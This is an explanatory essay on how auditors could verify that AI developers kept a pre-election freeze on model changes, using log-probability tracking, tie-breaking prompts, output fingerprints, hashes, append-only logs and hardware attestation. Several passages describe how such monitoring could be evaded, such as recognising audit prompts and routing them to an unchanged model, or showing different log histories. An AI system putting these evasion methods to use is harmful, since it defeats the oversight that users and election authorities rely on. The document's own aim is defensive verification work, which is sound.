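Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI developers on how much outsiders can already check, using the developers' public documents and what an ordinary API customer can see. All nine put a date or version number in their model names. Five developers' documents describe snapshots that customers can pin. Two publish a list of which snapshot each alias points to.

None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering a request is the one the developer evaluated. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers call a snapshot dated 7 August 2025, and the report doesn't link those names to that snapshot. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version of Claude Opus 4.7 in its report. But some of the results came from other internal versions, and customers can identify the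 version they are using only by Anthropic's label.

Eight of the nine publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety, such as a new filter or a shift in what the model refuses. An empty changelog during a freeze would therefore be weak evidence that the freeze was kept.

Developers' terms of service can also hinder auditors. Six of the nine restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses against competing products that could cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith testing in the public interest. A developer that announces a freeze can give its auditors written permission without waiting for such a law.

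### A one-letter prompt

A freeze is easier to check than a model's identity, because the auditor only needs to know whether the system has changed since the window opened. Comparing the API's current answers with its past ones is the right comparison for this, and it is the only one that customers of a closed model can make, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in AI services.

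*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to check whether the model behind an API has changed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A *log probability* is the natural logarithm of that probability, so a 50% chance becomes −0.69 and a 1% chance becomes −4.6. Some APIs report the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

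The auditor repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token back. It doesn't matter which token comes back. Further training usually changes all of a model's weights a little, so it shifts the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens, even for a prompt that has nothing to do with the training. A new system prompt can shift them too.

The reported numbers also wobble when nothing has changed, because they depend slightly on which chip handles the request and on what else it is processing. The auditor therefore compares averages from two periods:

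S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here m is the number of different tokens in the reports, āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier period, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the later one. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.60 and −3.00 before the window and −0.52, −1.90 and −2.88 during it. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.12, so S is 0.44/3, or about 0.15.

To judge whether 0.15 is more than normal variation, the auditor pools the samples from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and calculates S again. If only 3 of 10,000 random splits give a value of 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.0003, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

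Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on five small open models and 58 altered versions of each. It could detect a single step of further training on one example. Given a changed and an unchanged model, the method ranked the changed one as more suspicious about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for an earlier method that compares longer answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method and $146 with the earlier one.

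They then tracked 189 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, which companies other than the developer often host. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one at xAI's 14, in Grok 4.

No company confirmed any of the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some early cases, xAI and the hosting company Fireworks AI did not reply. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The 37 cases therefore show that the served systems behaved differently, but not that anyone swapped a model.

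### When the service reports only text

Many services hide log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used prompts that leave a model almost undecided between two tokens. At zero temperature, a model should always choose the most likely token, so the same prompt normally gets the same first word. When two tokens are nearly tied, small numerical variations between runs can change which one is chosen, so the answer varies. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the two answers still appears.

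To find such prompts, the auditor first sends a thousand or more very short ones, three times each, and keeps any that get more than one answer. This worked on about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints the researchers searched, but they searched only cheap ones. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, and later sends each prompt three more times.

If two tokens are exactly tied, a sample of only three answers will all agree by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, which makes the tie look broken. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

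Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different model twice its size on 29 January. Customers who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name. This match is better evidence that the method works than any of the 37 unconfirmed cases.

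To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if the answers had been steady for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. In a 14-day freeze, an auditor using that rule could not confirm a change made in the last four days until after the vote, and could never confirm one that lasted only a weekend.

A third method works on the newest models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to pick an item from a short list, such as a number, letter or colour. Each model picks some items more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. To catch resellers that pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, the researchers put five such prompts to a service 50 times each and compared the counts with a stored record of 1,000 answers per prompt. In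 four models they examined more closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time.

Before the freeze window, the auditor would collect the stored record from the developer's own service. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the record would cost $0.96 and each later check $0.048, so daily checks for 14 days would bring the total to about $1.63.

Miao and colleagues also changed the system prompt or settings while keeping the model the same. This often set off the test, which is a nuisance for someone investigating a reseller but useful for checking a freeze that covers prompts as well as weights. The largest changes set off the test every time for GPT-6 Sol, but some of them never did for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test could therefore miss a prompt edit made during a freeze.

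### Three false alarms a fortnight

A monitor that runs every hour will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The two weeks up to and including election day contain 14 × 24 = 336 hourly tests. If the auditor raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 1%, a perfectly frozen system will produce 336 × 0.01, or about three, false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

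1 − 0.99³³⁶ ≈ 97%.

An auditor who published every alarm would accuse nearly every honest developer of breaking its promise, probably in the last days of a campaign.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole fortnight at 5%, the auditor needs a much stricter threshold for each test. If the tests are independent, the threshold α has to satisfy 1 − (1 − α)³³⁶ = 0.05, which gives α ≈ 0.00015. Dividing 0.05 by 336 gives almost the same figure, and this simpler rule keeps the overall chance at or below 5% even if the tests overlap and so tend to produce false alarms together. The auditor also needs at least about 6,700 shuffles to measure a p-value that small, because with 1,000 shuffles the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001.

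Each additional system the auditor watches requires an even stricter threshold. Watching 20 endpoints would take 6,720 tests, each with a threshold of about 0.000007. With a stricter threshold, the auditor would also miss more real changes, particularly small ones.

Testing less often allows a looser threshold, about 0.0037 with one test a day. The auditor could also keep testing hourly and collect a fresh set of samples whenever a result falls below 1%. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the second result is below 1.5%, the chance of a false alarm each hour is 0.01 × 0.015 = 0.00015, as before. The second test costs almost nothing, but a change that lasts only an hour or two might be gone before the auditor finishes the test.

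Chauvin and colleagues used an even stricter rule in their live tracking of log probabilities. They compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the next 24 and recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule suits a researcher who wants few false alarms from 189 endpoints, but it would be less suitable for catching a change as brief as Grok's 16 hours of altered instructions in July 2025. A change of that length would fill at most two-thirds of a 24-hour run, so S would reach only about two-thirds of its full size.

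Two weeks without alarms is also weak evidence that a developer kept its freeze. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the text-only study's eight changes equate to about 2.4. At those rates, an endpoint under no freeze would go 14 days without a detectable change 91% to 97% of the time. The monitor is useful for catching a developer that breaks its freeze, but a lack of alarms can't show that the developer held back any changes.

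### What a monitor can miss or misread

Only a minority of services provide log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A developer can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 when customers called it through OpenRouter, though not through OpenAI's own API.

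The text-only method has trouble with models that reason before they answer, because the first token they produce belongs to the reasoning. On two Amazon cloud endpoints, the API hid that reasoning and the method failed. Miao and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level, so an auditor who copied their approach would not be testing the mode that many people use.

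Moving a model to different chips in the week before an election could also set off an alarm, because the log probabilities may shift even though the weights and prompts are the same. Chauvin and colleagues argue that developers should disclose any systematic change in outputs, whatever its source. That seems right for a freeze, because Anthropic's routing errors in 2025 showed that changes to servers can make answers worse. But a move to different chips would breach a freeze only if the policy explicitly covered such moves.

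The outputs also can't show which part of the system changed. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves this for one simple case. A developer can get any pattern of answers that a model could in principle produce either by changing the weights or by leaving them alone and adjusting the token probabilities afterwards, and someone who sees only the answers can't tell which method was used. An auditor who detects a change on 9 May therefore can't tell from the outputs whether the permitted classifier or a forbidden model caused it.

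A log probability test may miss a narrow change. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks questions about one candidate. The filter doesn't affect the test prompt "x", so the log probabilities don't change. An auditor can detect the filter only by asking about that candidate, and so also needs a set of election questions to ask every day.

Answers to those questions are hardest to interpret in the consumer apps that most voters use. ChatGPT's answers vary with what it finds on the web and what it remembers about the user, and the app doesn't show log probabilities. An auditor can reduce this variation by using new accounts with memory off and asking about settled facts, but the variation that remains will hide small changes.

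Finally, a developer could cheat by recognising the audit requests and sending them to the old model while everyone else gets the new one. A request for one token in reply to "x" is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues think that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and do more damage to a company's reputation than the hidden update would have done. That is plausible for a large company, but the reputational damage depends on somebody finding out. Auditors can make cheating harder by using ordinary-looking prompts, varying them, and sending them from accounts the developer doesn't know about.

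### Hashes and append-only logs

Outsiders need the developer's help to get stronger evidence. The simplest step is for the developer to publish hashes, the short strings that election officials use to compare voting-machine files with the approved version. Camargo proposes a manifest with separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the search component, the sampling settings and any rules that adjust the output. A hash doesn't reveal a secret prompt, but if the developer later shows the prompt to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text is the same.

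If an entry records a setting with only a hundred possible values, anyone can hash all hundred and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it and giving the string only to the auditor.

Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Large developers could do the same for their own models without revealing the weights.

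A published hash commits the developer to a particular file, but it doesn't show that the file is in use. It could publish the hash of its old model on 1 May while serving the new one.

An append-only log protects the record of changes from later editing. In the simplest design, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ),

where H is the hash function and entryₜ is the latest change. If the developer alters the entry for 8 May, that day's hash changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who wrote down the hash on 10 May would see that the history no longer matched.

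*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to cheat with such a log. The operator can show different histories to different readers, or show an old copy that lacks the latest entries. Readers can catch both by comparing their records, so it helps if several organisations, such as a newspaper, a university and the election authority, each save the latest hash every day. Comparing records won't reveal a change that the developer never logged.

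It also matters who runs the log. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system of signed records that tracks a model from its training data to its release. The system's guarantees hold only if whoever keeps the records is honest, and the paper suggests that either independent parties or the companies that sell models could keep them. For an election freeze, an independent body would be the better choice.

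Developers could also sign individual answers. *AEX* (2026) proposes an addition to existing APIs that would attach a signed record to each answer, linking the answer to the request. If a chatbot gave someone the wrong closing time for the polls, they could then prove it. The signature alone would not show which version of the system had produced the answer.

### Attestation by hardware

A developer can show what software it is running by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how an outsider checks one through *remote attestation*. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key tied to the hardware. The outsider uses the chip maker's certificates to check the signature, then compares the measurement with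 the value the developer published. If the developer has loaded different software, the two won't match.

AI companies are interested in this mainly because it can assure users that nobody at the company is reading their chats. It works on some of the graphics chips that run large models, such as Nvidia's H100. According to Shiina and colleagues, Apple publishes the measurements for its Private Cloud Compute service in a public log, and OpenAI and Anthropic are doing similar work.

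In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for this work, lists software updates among the difficulties. Each update to the measured software produces a new measurement, which users have to learn is legitimate. A freeze would remove much of that difficulty for two weeks, since the expected measurement would change only when the exception log included a reason.

Imamura points out that when software is closed, a matching measurement shows that a file with that hash is running, but not what the file does. This helps very little in judging whether a model is safe. It is much more useful for checking a freeze, because identical measurements on 1 May and 14 May mean the measured software is the same on both dates.

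Attestation leaves several gaps. Each attestation covers one machine, so a developer could attest a hundred servers and send voters' questions to other servers. Shiina and colleagues describe a way to prevent this by setting up the user's encrypted connection directly with the attested software. The measurement also covers only what the developer chose to put inside the sealed environment, so a search index, a user's saved memories or a filter on another server could change without affecting the measurement. Outsiders also have to trust the chip maker, and Imamura's guarantees don't cover physical attacks on the hardware, which in this case sits in the developer's data centres.

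Attestation might also help when the details of a change have to stay secret. Imamura proposes running an automated check inside the sealed environment and publishing a signed result tied to the hash of the secret file. A developer could then show that a revised system prompt had passed an agreed test, such as not naming any candidate, without revealing the prompt. Imamura has tested the idea only on a small program, and warns that a developer could run many checks and publish only the favourable results. The auditor would therefore have to choose the test before the freeze.

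A mathematical proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. *From Models to Services* describes zkLLM, a method that proves which model produced an answer without revealing the weights. It handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof, which is far too slow for a chatbot with a billion users. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone check proofs from commercial services on an ordinary computer, without seeing the weights or system prompt. A developer planning a freeze for the next election should not count on either method, but it could spot-check a few hundred answers if proofs become faster.

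### An audit before, during and after the window

These methods cover different gaps, so an audit should combine them. The procedure below is an original proposal that uses the dates of the sample schedule.

The auditor starts in mid-April with an inventory. The developer lists every component that shapes answers in the country holding the election and publishes a hash of each one that can be stored as a file. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal for routine disclosure provides a good checklist: system prompts, classifiers, search, routing, tools, how much computing each answer may use, and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. The freeze inventory should add the weights and the types of chip, so that a move to new hardware doesn't cause a dispute.

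In the same weeks, the auditor measures how much the system's answers normally vary. It samples log probabilities hourly for several days and collects 1,000 answers to each choice prompt. The auditor also sets the alarm thresholds and deposits them with a third party, so that no one can accuse it of loosening them after seeing the results.

The auditor's checks should also be tested before the freeze. The developer could make two or three small changes, such as adding a line to the system prompt, without telling the auditor which days they will happen. If the auditor misses them, finding no changes during the freeze will be very little evidence that the developer kept it.

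From 1 May the auditor samples the API every hour, runs the choice prompts once a day and puts the election questions to the consumer apps. It has to do all of this from accounts in the country concerned, because the developer may be updating the product everywhere else. When the developer releases its safer model abroad on 5 May, the results should change clearly for accounts in other countries but not for accounts in this one. If neither group's results change, the monitor probably isn't working.

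An alarm should go first to the developer and the outside panel, and the developer should have a short deadline, perhaps 24 hours, to explain it. Announcing the alarm immediately would let a campaign use an accusation that nobody had checked, but it would be worse to keep it secret until after the vote if the change was doing harm.

In the sample schedule, the freeze was due to end on 16 May, two days after the vote, but the recount extends it to 23 May. The auditor keeps monitoring until that date, then compares the changes it detected with the exception log.

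| | In the exception log | Not in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor detected a change | Check that the time and the affected component agree | Ask for the server records for those hours; look for new hardware, a false alarm or a breach |
| Auditor detected nothing | Normal for a narrow change, such as one corrected address | Invisible to this comparison |

The bottom-right entry, which counts changes missing from both lists, is the worrying one, but the other three entries give a rough estimate of it. Suppose the log contains 12 changes, the auditor detected 11, and 9 appear on both lists. Three changes are then only in the log and two only in the auditor's results. If the two lists are independent, the estimated number missing from both is 3 × 2/9, or about 0.7. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many animals they missed in two rounds of trapping.

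The estimate works better for careless omissions than for deliberate ones. A developer hiding a change would choose one the auditor was unlikely to detect, so the lists would no longer be independent. The two unlogged changes could also be false alarms, which would make the estimate too high.

For anything still unexplained, the auditor needs to see the developer's deployment records, which show who changed what and when. The developer should agree to provide this access before the freeze begins, because its lawyers would treat a request made after a close election result as an accusation. It should also keep the records for several months. To keep commercial details confidential, the auditor can publish only the date of each change, the component affected and whether the change was within the rules.
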